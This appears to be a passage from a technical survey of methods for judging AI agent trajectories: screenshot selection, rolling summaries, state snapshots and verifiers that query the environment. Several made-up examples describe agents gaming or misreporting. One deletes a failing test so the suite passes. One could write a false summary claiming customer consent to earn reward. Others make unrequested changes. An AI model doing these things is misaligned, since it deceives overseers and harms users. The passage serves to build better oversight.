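The Universal Verifier's design still helps when the judges use the same model. Running on GPT-4o, it had a kappa of 0.53 on the in-house set, compared with 0.31 for WebVoyager's judge. Running on o4-mini, it had 0.59, compared with 0.44 for WebJudge. A better rubric accounts for some of the gain. When o4-mini scored against a rubric written by GPT-5.2 instead of its own, kappa rose from 0.59 to 0.66.

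Selecting by relevance doesn't guarantee a better judge either. With GPT-5.2, WebVoyager's judge, which selects screenshots by position, had a higher kappa than WebJudge on both sets. WebJudge became too strict with the newer model and rejected 57% of the in-house successes. Its rules about filters may have contributed, since a more careful model would apply them more literally.

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling*, compared judges limited to ten screenshots each. One used the last ten. Another, AdaptRubric, used the first and last screenshots and those around important actions, such as entering text or submitting a form. On 1,409 trajectories from computers, phones and websites, the average F1 over eight models was 84.9 for the last ten and 86.6 for AdaptRubric, which scored higher with every model, by 0.2 to 3.2 points. AdaptRubric also used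 more detailed criteria, so the 1.7-point average gain reflects both the criteria and the selection of screenshots.

### Which methods keep the filter

For the 40-step fare task, each method would give the scorer the following evidence that the fare was refundable:

| Method | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Last screenshot with all actions | The click on the box, but not its result |
| Last 10 screenshots | None |
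| Last 30 screenshots | The ticked box in screenshots 11 and 12 |
| All text with the latest screenshot | The click and the agent's comments, but not the result |
| Every frame, with repeated patches removed | The tick when it appears |
| WebJudge | The click, and the ticked box if those screenshots are rated 3 or higher |
| Universal Verifier | The click, and up to k screenshots chosen for this requirement |
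| Screenshots around important actions | The ticked box, if the selector counts setting a filter as important |

Selecting steps by relevance can drop evidence of failure. Suppose, in a harder version of the task, that the agent changes the date at step 11 and the website silently clears the box. Screenshot 8 still looks like strong evidence of success, while screenshot 11 shows an ordinary list of flights with an empty box. A selector that favors signs of progress could keep screenshot 8 and drop screenshot 11, and the judge would then accept a non-refundable fare. The Universal Verifier's preference for later screenshots helps only if the verifier gives both screenshots the same rating. Keeping the last 30 screenshots would preserve the empty box, and temporal pruning would keep the change if the scorer detected it.

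### Side effects that relevance misses

Suppose that in the same run the extras page at step 25 has travel insurance already selected, and the agent clicks "Continue" without removing it. The customer didn't ask for insurance and the task doesn't mention it, so neither WebJudge's key points nor the Universal Verifier's criteria are likely to include it. In the matrix above, screenshot 25 has a low rating in every column, and the verifier drops it. The action list shows only a click on "Continue". The scorer's remaining clue is that the total on the payment page is higher than the fare at step 12.

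Raising k helps only if it becomes large enough to let in screenshots with almost no relevance to the task.

The Universal Verifier's separate search for side effects is meant to catch such cases. But it is a single model call, so it can't examine each screenshot as closely as the relevance-rating step does. Across three benchmarks and two agents, the verifier found between 2 and 20 side-effect errors per 1,000 trajectories, far fewer than the 400 or more hallucinations. Side effects may be this rare in tasks that mostly involve looking things up, but the count excludes any that the verifier missed.

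Selecting by what changed is safer here than selecting by relevance. Temporal pruning would keep the insurance box because the page is new, and AdaptRubric might keep it because the agent submitted a form. A developer who prefers relevance ratings could add a general criterion to the matrix, such as "shows something added, bought or changed that the user didn't ask for". This would need no extra rating calls, because the Universal Verifier already rates each screenshot against all the criteria at once. Another option is to let the scorer look up any screenshot, so that it can go back to step 25 when it finds an unexplained total at step 40.

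## Summaries written as the agent works

Truncation and selection keep some steps exactly as recorded and drop the rest. A summary can cover every step, but it replaces the record with a model's account of it. The developer has to decide which model writes the summary and whether that model rewrites the whole summary after each step or only adds to it.

### A scorer that writes its own summary

Lee, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *PRInTS*, built a process reward model that keeps a rolling summary while an agent answers research questions with web searches, page visits and code. Before each step, the agent drafts four versions of it and carries out the one that the scorer rates highest. A single model writes the summary and gives the score, using a different prompt for each:

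- summary: h_t = f_S(q, h_(t−1), o_(t−1), s_t, a_t)
- score: ĝ_t = f_I(q, h_(t−1), o_(t−1), s_t, a_t)

Here q is the user's question, h the summary, s_t and a_t the proposed reasoning and action, and o_(t−1) the result of the previous tool call. The scorer receives that result in full, so it can check the proposed step against it. One step later, the scorer has only what the summary kept of it. A single very long web page can still overflow the input, because nothing shortens the newest result.

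The scorer learns to predict information gain, which is how much a step changes the agent's chance of reaching the right answer. To estimate it, Lee and colleagues let an agent continue from each step M = 8 times. If m_t is the share of continuations that end correctly, the gain is

g_t = (m_t − m_(t−1)) × M/2

which runs from −4 to 4. In one example, the question was about something the director of a Frank Zappa documentary did in July 1965. The agent suspected from memory that the director was not yet alive then, and half of its continuations from this point succeeded. Searching for his date of birth raised the share to 0.875, a gain of 1.5. Assuming that the question was wrong and searching for a film premiere instead lowered it to zero, a gain of −2.

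These labels are noisy. With eight continuations, the variance of m_t was 0.011, so the standard deviation of g_t is about 0.6 if the errors in neighbouring estimates are independent. A labelled gain of half a point could easily be due to chance.

The scorer starts as Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and training alternates between its two jobs. In one pass through the data, it imitates summaries that the larger Qwen3-32B wrote. In the next, it practises scoring through reinforcement learning on 2,294 pairs of alternative steps, and the cycle runs four times. The reward for a score is

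r = 1 − |g − ĝ|/M + w × r_c

where r_c is positive if the scorer ranks the better step of the pair higher and negative if it doesn't. The weight w is the difference in gain between the two steps divided by M, so close pairs, whose order may be noise, count for less.

When this scorer chose its steps, a Qwen3-32B agent's average accuracy over three benchmarks rose from 29.5% to 38.8%. A stronger agent, built specially for research questions, improved from 62.9% to 66.8%.

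### Summaries compared with the raw history

Lee and colleagues also replaced the summary with raw steps. The table shows the accuracy of the Qwen3-32B agent on two of the benchmarks, FRAMES and GAIA, averaged over three runs. The last column weights every question equally, assuming 300 questions for FRAMES and 39 and 52 for the two GAIA levels, which are the sizes that fit the reported percentages.

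| What the scorer reads about earlier steps | FRAMES | GAIA level 1 | GAIA level 2 | Average of the three | Average per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scorer | 49.3 | 35.1 | 23.7 | 36.0 | 44.5 |
| Last step | 56.3 | 44.5 | 25.7 | 42.2 | 51.1 |
| Last two steps | 61.0 | 44.5 | 26.9 | 44.1 | 54.8 |
| Last four steps | 57.0 | 37.6 | 25.0 | 39.9 | 50.8 |
| Full raw history | 55.7 | 38.5 | 24.4 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
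| Its own rolling summary | 58.7 | 49.6 | 33.3 | 47.2 | 54.4 |
| Rolling summary by Qwen3-32B | 54.7 | 44.5 | 29.5 | 42.9 | 50.3 |

The summary beats the full history by 7.7 points on the reported average and by 4.6 points when every question counts equally. It also leads the last two steps on the reported average, but the two are roughly level under equal weighting, because the summary gained about five GAIA questions and lost about seven FRAMES questions.

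The comparison with raw histories may also be unfair. Lee and colleagues trained their scorer on summaries, and they don't report whether they trained a separate one for each raw input. If they only swapped the input at test time, the scorer was tested on a format it wasn't trained on, and longer histories would have differed most from its training data. If they did retrain it, long histories are harder for a model of this size. Either explanation fits the low scores for four steps and for the full history.

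In the last row, the much larger Qwen3-32B wrote the summaries and the 4-billion-parameter model learned only to score. Accuracy still fell to 42.9%, below the result for the last two steps. Much of the advantage in the row above therefore seems to come from training one model on both tasks, which is another confound. Lee and colleagues suggest that learning to summarize teaches the scorer which details matter. To isolate the effect of the representation, they would have had to give the same extra training to a model that scores raw histories.

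A developer who needs step scores could reasonably start with the last two steps, which need no summarizing, and move to a rolling summary if it does better on their own tasks. We can infer little from this result about outcome scores, because they usually depend on older evidence.

### Rewriting a summary or writing each note once

A per-step digest avoids rewriting, because each note depends only on the task and one step:

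d_t = D(u, s_t, a_t, o_t)

The scorer reads d_1 to d_T in order, as it does with the per-step text in Wan and colleagues' SeekJudge.

Rewriting is risky because a fact has to survive every new version. Suppose the summary picks up a fact at step 5, and each rewrite keeps it with probability 0.98. By step 50 there have been 45 rewrites, so the fact is still there with probability

0.98^45 ≈ 0.40

A digest that keeps a fact with probability 0.98 when it writes the note still has it at step 50 with probability 0.98. The difference grows if the verdict depends on several facts:

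| What the scorer needs at step 50 | Rolling summary | Per-step digest |
|---|---|---|
| One fact from step 5 | 40% | 98% |
| One fact from a random step | 64% | 98% |
| Three facts, from steps 5, 20 and 45 | 20% | 94% |

The rate of 0.98 is made up, and the calculation assumes that a fact is equally likely to survive each rewrite, whatever happened before. Real summarizers probably keep some kinds of fact much more reliably than others. If half of all facts survived every rewrite and the other half survived each one with probability 0.96, the average rate at the start would still be 0.98, but 58% of the facts from step 5 would reach step 50. Almost all the lost facts would then be ones that look unimportant, such as the unrequested travel insurance in the fare example.

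Digests also have weaknesses. They grow with the trajectory, so at 60 tokens per step, a 500-step task needs 30,000 tokens. The scorer also has to work out how the notes relate to each other. In the harder version of the fare task, where the website silently clears the refundable box at step 11, a model writing the note for that step might not mention the empty box, because its input doesn't show that the agent ticked it at step 8. A rolling summarizer also reads the earlier summary, so it could detect the change. Giving the digest writer the previous observation as well would solve this problem but make the input longer.

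A developer only needs a rolling summary if the score is due while the agent is still working. Once the run is over, a model can write the summaries with the later steps in view. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Self-Sum* to prepare example summaries for training an agent. They had a model read each successful trajectory in full before it wrote the intermediate summaries, so that errors in one summary would not carry over into the next.

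Rewriting the summary less often also helps preserve facts, although each rewrite then has to compress more. At the same rate per rewrite, a fact survives two rewrites with probability 0.96, but a model that condenses 60,000 tokens into one page will probably lose more each time than one that adds a single step.

### What summaries lose

Summaries of an agent's work tend to become smoother than the events. The following examples use made-up versions of the flight tasks:

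| Detail | In the record | In a careless summary | What the scorer can no longer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value | The card was charged 240 dollars, after a quote of 190 | "Paid for the flight and bags" | Whether the customer paid the right price |
| Failed attempt | The first payment call timed out, and the agent repeated it | "Completed the payment" | Whether she paid twice |
| Order | The agent booked, then asked for her consent | "Booked the flight with her consent" | Whether the agent broke the policy |
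| Doubt | The agent clicked the refundable box, but the page didn't change | "Filtered for refundable fares" | Whether the filter worked |

Each summary sounds like a success, so these losses are likely to produce false positives. Doubt about whether an action worked is especially easy to lose, because "clicked the box" and "applied the filter" differ by only a few words.

*Scaling LLM Multi-turn RL with End-to-end Summarization-based Context Management* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) prints real summaries that agents wrote for their own use. One agent had to count the pairs in a list of 13 students in which the later student is taller. Its summary gives a count of 41 so far, with every pair checked up to (4,6), and lists (5,7) as the next pair. But if the agent took the pairs in order, the count is only 38 at (4,6) and reaches 41 at (5,6). The count and the next pair are therefore consistent,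 but the last checked pair is wrong. A scorer that saw only this summary could conclude that the agent was about to skip seven comparisons.

That summary comes from an agent that had learned to summarize through reinforcement learning. Before the training, its summary of the same task included a count of 28 but no position.

Another summary, from an untrained agent working on a search question, records that the World Bank Group had 189 member countries in 2012, "aligning with" a clue that mentions 187. A careful scorer can still detect the mismatch because the summary includes both numbers. If the agent rewrote the summary again, it could drop the numbers and keep only the statement that the clue matched.

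### Fixed fields

A summarizer is less likely to skip a kind of information if the format has a field for it. In *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) summarize the work of coding agents in four fields: task goal, context explored, edits executed and path overview. They instruct the summarizer to describe only the actions and edits it can observe, and not to infer whether those were correct or guess at reasoning that isn't in the record.

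The format below has their four fields, filled in for a made-up task, and two more that a scorer would need:

```
TASK GOAL
  Make the date parser accept 29 February in leap years.

CONTEXT EXPLORED
  Steps 1-5:  parser.py, test_dates.py

EDITS EXECUTED
  Step 6:   parser.py, replaced the leap-year rule
  Step 12:  test_dates.py, deleted the test for the year 1900

PATH OVERVIEW
  Reproduced the error, edited the parser, ran the tests,
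  edited the tests, ran them again, submitted.

RESULTS RETURNED (added)
  Step 9:   41 tests passed, 1 failed (year 1900)
  Step 13:  41 tests passed

NOT CONFIRMED (added)
  Whether the parser now rejects 29 February 1900
```

A free-form summary could reduce all this to "fixed the parser, and all tests pass". That would be accurate about the last test run but omit the deleted test. Under the rule against inferring correctness, the summarizer can't write that the agent fixed the parser, but it can still copy the test results, because a tool returned them. The step numbers preserve the order of events.

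The summary format in PRInTS has separate fields for confirmed knowledge, uncertainty and abandoned hypotheses, which helps preserve doubts and failed attempts. The summarizer must also keep everything from the previous summary unless something contradicts or replaces it, and justify whatever it removes. Such rules slow the loss of facts but let the summary grow.

Duan and colleagues wrote their summaries to estimate an agent's benchmark score from a small sample of tasks, not to score single trajectories. One of their measurements suggests that the summaries would be a poor basis for an outcome score. They turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and compared different agents' attempts at the same task:

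Δ = d(pass, fail) − ½ [d(pass, pass) + d(fail, fail)]

Here d is the average distance between two attempts with the outcomes shown. A larger Δ means that successes and failures are easier to tell apart. Δ was 0.033 for the submitted code patches, 0.005 for the whole summaries, and 0.020 for the summaries' edits field alone.

Some of this is intentional, since the summarizer wasn't allowed to judge correctness. A language model might also find differences that a small embedding model misses. Still, a developer should give the scorer the patch along with the summary. The summarizer also read the benchmark's reference solution to help it recognize the relevant files. A developer who reuses the format should omit the solution, because new tasks don't come with one and the summary could leak hints from it.

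### How much the summarizer matters

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *What and When to Distill*, tested summaries by two judges of very different ability. They trained a 7-billion-parameter agent with reinforcement learning on ALFWorld and WebShop. The outcome decided whether training made an attempt's actions more or less likely, and feedback on the attempt adjusted how strongly each action changed. In some versions, the feedback was a short diagnosis that a judge wrote after reading the trajectory. The table shows the trained agent's success rates:

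| Feedback | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary GRPO | 75.3% | 64.1% |
| Diagnosis by Qwen2.5-7B | 76.4% | 69.2% |
| Diagnosis by Kimi-K2.6 | 86.7% | 78.1% |
| The environment's own response to each action | 90.0% | 80.1% |

Diagnoses from the stronger judge, Kimi, improved results by about nine to ten points more than those from the weaker judge, Qwen. But Kimi also had a context window of 256,000 tokens, compared with Qwen's 32,000, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of ability from that of context length. Li and colleagues think the smaller window cut off evidence in WebShop's long pages. Truncation can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was slightly larger on ALFWorld, where the observations are short.

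Neither judge's diagnoses did better than the environment's raw responses. When Kimi could also read a successful attempt at the same task, its diagnoses gave 89.4% and 81.8%, about the same as the raw responses. So even a good summary may add little if the original feedback is short enough to use directly.

A larger summarizer isn't always a better one. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReSum*, gave search agents a separate model that summarizes their history whenever the context window is nearly full. With a 3-billion-parameter agent on GAIA, accuracy depended heavily on that model:

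| Summarizer | Agent's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 25.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-30B after training on about 9,000 example summaries | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 40.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-671B | 39.2% |

After training, the 30-billion-parameter summarizer outperformed one with nearly eight times as many parameters. These figures measure how well an agent works from a summary, not how well a scorer judges from one. The summarizers also suggested what to do next, so a small agent may have benefited from a larger model's reasoning as well as its summary of the history. Using GPT-OSS-120B as the summarizer added 14.9 points for the 3-billion-parameter agent but only 6.5 for a 30-billion-parameter one.

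A summarizer's reasoning can also mislead a scorer. If the summarizer wrongly decides that the customer agreed, the scorer will treat her agreement as fact.

### Agents that compress their own context

Some agents now work from compressed histories themselves, which complicates training. In ReSum, when the context window is nearly full, the agent continues from only the question and a summary of its history. A run with K summaries therefore becomes K + 1 training examples, one for each segment. Only the last segment contains the final answer, so the developer has to decide what reward to give the others.

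Wu and colleagues compare the final answer with the known correct one and calculate a single GRPO advantage for the whole run, using the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. They then assign this advantage to every segment of the run.

An early search that led to the right answer gets credit this way, but so does a useless search in the same run. The training changes how the agent searches and uses summaries, but not the summaries themselves, because another model writes them.

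SUPO, a method by Lu and colleagues, trains the agent to write its own summaries as well as to call tools. It gives each summary the same advantage as the tool calls around it, so summaries that tend to precede correct answers become more likely.

SUPO calculates the group's mean reward over runs and reached 53% accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions. A version that calculates the mean over segments reached 49%. If two successful runs have one segment each and two failed runs have three each, the mean over runs is 0.5, and the advantages are 1 for successes and −1 for failures. The mean over segments is 0.25 because each failure counts three times, and the advantages become about 1.73 and −0.58.

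SUPO also excludes from the update any run that hits the limit on steps or summaries before giving an answer. Without this exclusion, accuracy was 44%. Lu and colleagues argue that penalizing such runs discourages long runs even when their summaries are good. ReSum instead counts a run that exceeds its budget as a failure.

Ordinary GRPO without summaries reached 39%, but it had one 64,000-token window per run while SUPO could use three. The trained SUPO agent also made 19.2 tool calls per question, compared with 6.7. Much of SUPO's advantage probably comes from having room to search longer. On function-calling puzzles, where both methods had 32,000 tokens in total, SUPO led by only 47.7% to 44.5%.

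In Self-Sum, the agent also decides when to summarize. Wang and colleagues add two rewards for this, one for the timing of the summaries and one for their content. The agent gets them only if it completes the task, and each reward is split evenly over the M summaries in the run:

r = R_s / M

This discourages unnecessary summaries. But Wang and colleagues define the content reward by the run's success and the number of summaries, so an inaccurate summary in a successful run gets the same reward as an accurate one.

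*Qwen-CUA* (Qwen Team and Xlang Lab, 2026) avoids summaries. Its agent operates a computer through screenshots and keeps at most 20 of them. Past that limit, a fixed line of text replaces the ten oldest, while all the reasoning and actions stay. In training, a program scores a long run by checking the computer's final state, and each slice of the run receives that reward. Because no model rewrites the history, compressing it can't introduce false statements, but the agent wrote the text that remains about old steps.

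| System | What replaces the old context | Basis of the reward for every segment |
|---|---|---|
| ReSum | A summary by another model | The final answer |
| SUPO | The agent's own summary | The final answer |
| Self-Sum | The agent's own summary, when it chooses | Task success, with a bonus for the summaries |
| Qwen-CUA | A fixed line for each old screenshot | The computer's final state |

When all segments of a run share one reward, it is hard to learn from a single bad summary. Suppose the first summary in a booking run wrongly records that the customer consented, and the agent acts sensibly on it for two more segments. If the run fails, training discourages all three segments equally. Over many runs, training should still discourage false summaries more than accurate ones, as long as the false ones lead to failure more often.

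### Whose summary the scorer should read

None of these four systems scores a run from the agent's summary, so they offer no direct evidence on whether a scorer should read that summary or an independent one. The incentives favour an independent one. SUPO's reward depends on a check of the final answer, so a summary can raise the reward only by making a correct answer more likely. But the agent's summary, like its reasoning, is a claim about the earlier steps. If the reward came from a scorer that read the summary, the agent could also earn it by writing that the customer had agreed, whether or not this was true.

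The scorer may still need the agent's summary to judge individual steps, because after a reset that summary is the agent's only record of what happened earlier. If the summary wrongly records that the customer consented, booking the flight is a reasonable step, and the mistake was in writing the summary. A scorer that sees only an independent summary would penalize the booking, while one that sees only the agent's summary would find no mistake.

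The developer can give the scorer both the agent's summary, labeled as a claim, and notes that a separate model writes from a saved record of the agent's observations. The logging system can save each observation when it arrives, so the record includes those the agent later drops from its context. The scorer can then look more closely at any point where the summary and the notes disagree.

The separate model can also repeat the agent's mistakes, particularly if it relies on the agent's reasoning. The summarizer in PRInTS belongs to the scorer, but it is instructed to include what the agent believes and suspects, and it could list some of that as confirmed knowledge. One safeguard is to require a step number and a tool result for every entry in the confirmed knowledge field. A summarizer built on the same model as the agent may also misread a page in the same way the agent did, so a different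 model is safer.

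## Snapshots of the environment's state

Software copies the environment's state directly into a snapshot, which avoids the mistakes a model can make when writing a summary. A snapshot can also contain facts the agent never saw, such as the size of a compressed file. But it omits events that left no trace in the copied state.

### Kinds of snapshot

| Snapshot | What it contains | What it usually leaves out |
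|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | The visible part of the screen, with its layout and pictures | Anything off screen or behind another window |
| Accessibility tree | The page's elements as text, with values such as "ticked" | Layout, colours and pictures |
| Database or file state | Stored records, even if no page displays them | Unsaved edits, and data in other systems |
| Code patch | The lines that differ between the original code and the agent's version | The rest of the code, and changes outside the project |
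| State difference | Every stored value that changed, old and new | Changes that the agent later reversed |

A screenshot and an accessibility tree of the same page can support different verdicts. Lù and colleagues describe a user who asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and a judge with no screenshot accepted this claim. The tree was more useful in an example from *VeriCUA*, a system for checking computer-use agents (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The final screenshot of a shopping task showed cheap shoes, but the tree showed that the page was a keyword search instead of the required category page, and it listed prices above the user's limit.

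A document open on the screen may contain the right text even though the agent never saved it. VeriCUA therefore labels every reading as persistent, such as a file or a database row, or volatile, such as the current screen. When VeriCUA has access to the machine, only a persistent reading can confirm a requirement by itself.

### Comparing the state before and after

A final snapshot doesn't show which values the agent changed. That takes another snapshot from before the agent's first action. If E_0 is the starting state and E_T the final state, the difference is

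Δ(E_0, E_T) = {(field, old value, new value), for every field whose value changed}

Suppose a customer of an online shop asks an agent to send order 1042 to her office instead of her home, just this once. The developer saves the shop's order table before and after:

| Order and field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1042, item | Kettle | Kettle |
| 1042, delivery address | Home | Office |
| 1042, status | Pending | Pending |
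| 1042, last updated | 09:02 | 10:47 |
| 1043, item | Lamp | Lamp |
| 1043, delivery address | Home | Home |
| 1043, status | Pending | Pending |
| 1043, last updated | 09:05 | 09:05 |

The difference has two entries, the delivery address and the update time of order 1042. The database sets the update time automatically, so the developer excludes it. A program can then compare the rest with the change the customer asked for:

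- missing changes = required changes that are not in Δ
- extra changes = changes in Δ that the task did not require

The agent passes if both sets are empty, as they are here. The set of extra changes is useful because nobody has to predict what the agent might do wrong. If the agent had also redirected order 1043, the program would have found that change without a rule about that order.

Now suppose the agent also changed the default address in the customer's profile to her office address. The shop stores profiles in another table, so the record above doesn't include this change. Both sets are still empty, so the agent passes even though the customer's next order will go to the wrong place.

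Adding the profile table to the snapshot would solve this problem. But no snapshot of the shop's database would show that the agent had also changed an address in the delivery company's system. And if the agent cancelled order 1043 by mistake and then reinstated it, every field except the update time could return to its original value, although the customer may have received a cancellation notice.

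Larger snapshots also include changes that the agent didn't make. In a shared database, other customers place orders and scheduled jobs update stock while the agent works. Giving each run a private copy of the environment avoids most of these changes. Where that isn't possible, the developer can let the environment run for the same length of time without an agent and see which fields change.

### How the final page affects different labels

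The full results of Lù and colleagues' test with GPT-4o mini show that seeing the final page can improve the judge's assessments on one label and worsen them on another. In all four versions, the judge received the task and each step's URL, action and reasoning. It never saw the earlier pages, so the test doesn't compare a final snapshot with a full transcript.

| Form of the final page | Success precision | Success recall | Success F1 | Repetition precision | Repetition recall | Repetition F1 |
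|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree and screenshot | 62.1% | 81.7% | 70.6 | 92.5% | 16.8% | 28.4 |
| Tree | 61.5% | 86.1% | 71.7 | 78.6% | 46.4% | 58.3 |
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% | 70.8 | 92.3% | 18.5% | 30.8 |
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% | 66.7 | 78.1% | 59.1% | 67.3 |

The final page improved F1 for success by about four to five points, probably because it can show whether the agent's actions worked.

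Repetition is different because the evidence is already in the list of actions. If an agent clicks the same disabled button six times, a screenshot of the last page adds almost nothing. Yet GPT-4o mini found far fewer of the repetitive trajectories when it had a screenshot. Its warnings were more often right, so it seems to have reported only the most obvious loops.

Lù and colleagues suggest that the extra information distracts the judge. The test format may also have contributed. The judge answered every question in one response, so a page that looks finished could make it less likely to report problems of any kind. Its recall for side effects also fell, from 76.4% without the final page to 31.9% with a screenshot. A developer could test this explanation by asking about repetition in a separate call that contains only the actions.

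Stronger judges were much less sensitive to the form of the page:

| Judge | Success F1, tree | Success F1, screenshot | Repetition F1, tree | Repetition F1, screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.7 | 72.7 | 88.4 | 87.8 |
| GPT-4o | 75.9 | 73.7 | 87.9 | 86.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 75.0 | 73.7 | 79.6 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.7 | 70.8 | 58.3 | 30.8 |

The large drop in repetition F1 therefore mostly reflects a weakness in one small model from 2024. Lù and colleagues don't report results for the other three models without a final page, so the page may still have lowered those models' accuracy on repetition.

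All four judges did slightly better at judging success with the tree, but trees don't always help. When Sun and colleagues ran VeriCUA on recorded web tasks, where it could look up the page at any step, its accuracy was 80.0% with screenshots alone, 80.0% with screenshots and trees, and 76.7% with trees alone. Adding trees to the screenshots increased the share of cases it decided from specific evidence from 33% to 75%. It decided the remaining cases with a quick judgment of the whole recording.

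A scorer can also read what changed at every step. A judge from NNetNav, an earlier project on web agents, reads a model's descriptions of the differences between consecutive pages. When Lù and colleagues ran it on Llama 3.3, it had 52.5% precision and 82.4% recall. Their own judge, which used the same model but read the actions and the final tree, had 67.7% precision and 79.0% recall. The two judges also had different instructions and scoring scales, so the descriptions may not explain the different results.

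### Patches as snapshots of code

In a coding task, the state difference is a patch. It is usually far shorter than the trajectory, and it includes every edit to the project's files, even ones the agent never mentioned. In the earlier date-parser example, the patch would show that the agent deleted the test for the year 1900.

Even so, a scorer can do better if it also reads the trajectory. In Jain and colleagues' R2E-Gym experiment, adding the trajectory raised the share of bugs fixed by 5.2 percentage points, even though whether a bug is fixed depends only on the final code.

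There are two likely reasons. First, the patch contains only the changed lines, while the trajectory often includes the surrounding code, which the scorer may need to understand the edit. Second, the trajectory contains the results of tests that the agent ran. The original project and the patch are together enough to determine whether the tests pass, because a computer can rebuild the final code and run it. But a scorer that only reads can't run anything, and predicting what a program will do is hard, so the test output gives it usable information that it couldn't compute itself.

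To avoid including the whole trajectory, the developer can apply the patch to a clean copy of the project, run the tests, and give the scorer the patch and the results. If the code works only because the agent installed a missing package on its own machine, the patch won't show this, but tests on a clean copy will catch it.

Tests cover only what somebody thought to test, so the scorer still has to read the patch. The patch is not enough if the score also depends on how the agent worked, for example whether it opened a file it had no permission to read.

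### Querying the environment after the agent stops

Running the tests is one way to query an environment after the episode. Querying also works for phones and desktop computers if the developer keeps the environment running or restores it from a saved copy. The scorer can then look for the evidence it needs instead of relying on a snapshot that someone designed beforehand.

*ProRe* (Dai, Jiang et al., 2025) divides the work between two models. A general model reads the task and writes a simpler task that would reveal whether the agent succeeded. If the agent was asked to delete a file, the simpler task might be to check whether the file is still in its folder. A second agent, trained to operate phones, then carries out this probing task in the live app. It also turns both the original trajectory and its own findings into short claims. The general model compares the two sets of claims and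 gives a verdict.

Probing is easier than doing the original task. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, the same agent completed 66.7% of the probing tasks in an average of 6.2 steps, compared with 53.6% of the original tasks in 14.7 steps. But a third of the probes still failed, leaving the general model more dependent on claims from the original trajectory.

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes VAGEN, a system that checks the recording first and queries the environment only when necessary. VAGEN starts with the final screenshot and a short account of the agent's actions that leaves out its plans. If these aren't enough to judge the result, it opens earlier screenshots. If it still can't decide, it runs commands, executes Python code, or operates the computer with a mouse and keyboard. For a task to buy a book, it might open the shop's order page.

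VeriCUA follows a more formal procedure:

1. It looks through the device's apps, folders and database layouts to learn where evidence might be.
2. It writes a list of requirements for the final state.
3. For each important requirement, it writes small read-only checks, usually two that look in different places, and runs them.
4. It applies fixed rules to the results. One confirmation from stored data satisfies a requirement, while it takes two separate refutations to fail one. Anything else leaves the requirement open.

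The agent succeeds if it meets every mandatory requirement and fails if it misses any. If a mandatory requirement is unresolved and none has failed, VeriCUA abstains. The agent's message that it finished the task can help VeriCUA decide where to look, but isn't enough by itself to show that the agent met a requirement.

### Accuracy with live access

The table compares each system with the same experiment's most accurate judge that couldn't query the environment. ScienceBoard tests agents on scientific software.

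| System | Tasks and agent | Accuracy | Best judge without live access |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRe | Phone tasks, average of three agents | 93.7% | 88.4% |
| ProRe | 100 OSWorld tasks | 92.0% | 88.0% |
| VAGEN | OSWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 84.7% |
| VAGEN | OSWorld, UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| VAGEN | AndroidWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.1% | 87.9% |
| VeriCUA | AndroidWorld, Gemini 3 Flash | 90.5% | 78.4% |
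| VeriCUA | OSWorld, Gemini 3 Flash | 79.5% | 73.4% |
| VeriCUA | ScienceBoard, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.4% | 71.6% |

The table's figures aren't comparable across the three systems, because the agents, scoring models and labels all differ. VAGEN's OSWorld figures use human labels. Against the benchmark's own scripts, its accuracy on Claude's trajectories falls from 92.9% to 83.1%. Two annotators agreed that those scripts had wrongly rejected 34 of Claude's successes. In one, the agent had named a photo "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script accepted only a few other versions of the name. VeriCUA's figures use the official labels, and the judge it is compared with is weak because it reads only the instruction and the last screenshot.

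Cui and colleagues isolated the benefit of live access by removing VAGEN's tools. These accuracies are on OSWorld, against the scripts:

| Version of VAGEN | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All tools | 83.1% | 85.0% |
| No earlier screenshots | 80.5% | 82.2% |
| No commands or Python | 82.0% | 84.5% |
| No mouse and keyboard | 79.4% | 80.9% |
| No live access at all | 78.5% | 79.2% |

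Live access added 4.6 points for one agent and 5.8 for the other. The earlier screenshots added about 2.7 points for each, even though VAGEN could inspect the final state directly. Most of the benefit of live access came from operating the computer, and commands and code added little.

VeriCUA's results seem to point the other way. When it could only look at the screen on AndroidWorld, it reached a decision in 45% of cases and its accuracy was 77.0%. When it could also read files and databases, it decided 82% of cases and its accuracy rose to 90.5%, with no additional false positives. The likely explanation is that VeriCUA never presses anything, so its screen tools show only the page that is open, whereas VAGEN can use the interface to reach other pages. Both systems benefited from reaching evidence beyond the current screen.

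Live access doesn't help much without a good question. When Dai and colleagues gave ProRe's second agent a simple, fixed question about the state, accuracy on one agent's phone tasks rose only from 88.8% to 89.5%. It reached 91.4% when the general model wrote the probing tasks, and 93.1% when the system also compared claims. With about 116 tasks, each of the last two improvements amounts to roughly two verdicts, so their exact sizes aren't reliable.

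Better rewards also led to a better agent. Cui and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on about 6,000 synthetic desktop tasks, using a different scorer in each run. Its success rate on OSWorld rose from 22.4% to 34.3% with VAGEN and to 30.5% with ProRe. Judges that read only the recording raised it less.

These methods are slower and more expensive than reading a recording. ProRe costs about 6 cents per task, compared with 1 to 2 cents for the judges that Dai and colleagues tested. VeriCUA takes about 97 seconds to check one phone task. That may be acceptable when each attempt by the agent is also slow and expensive.

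### When the verifier abstains

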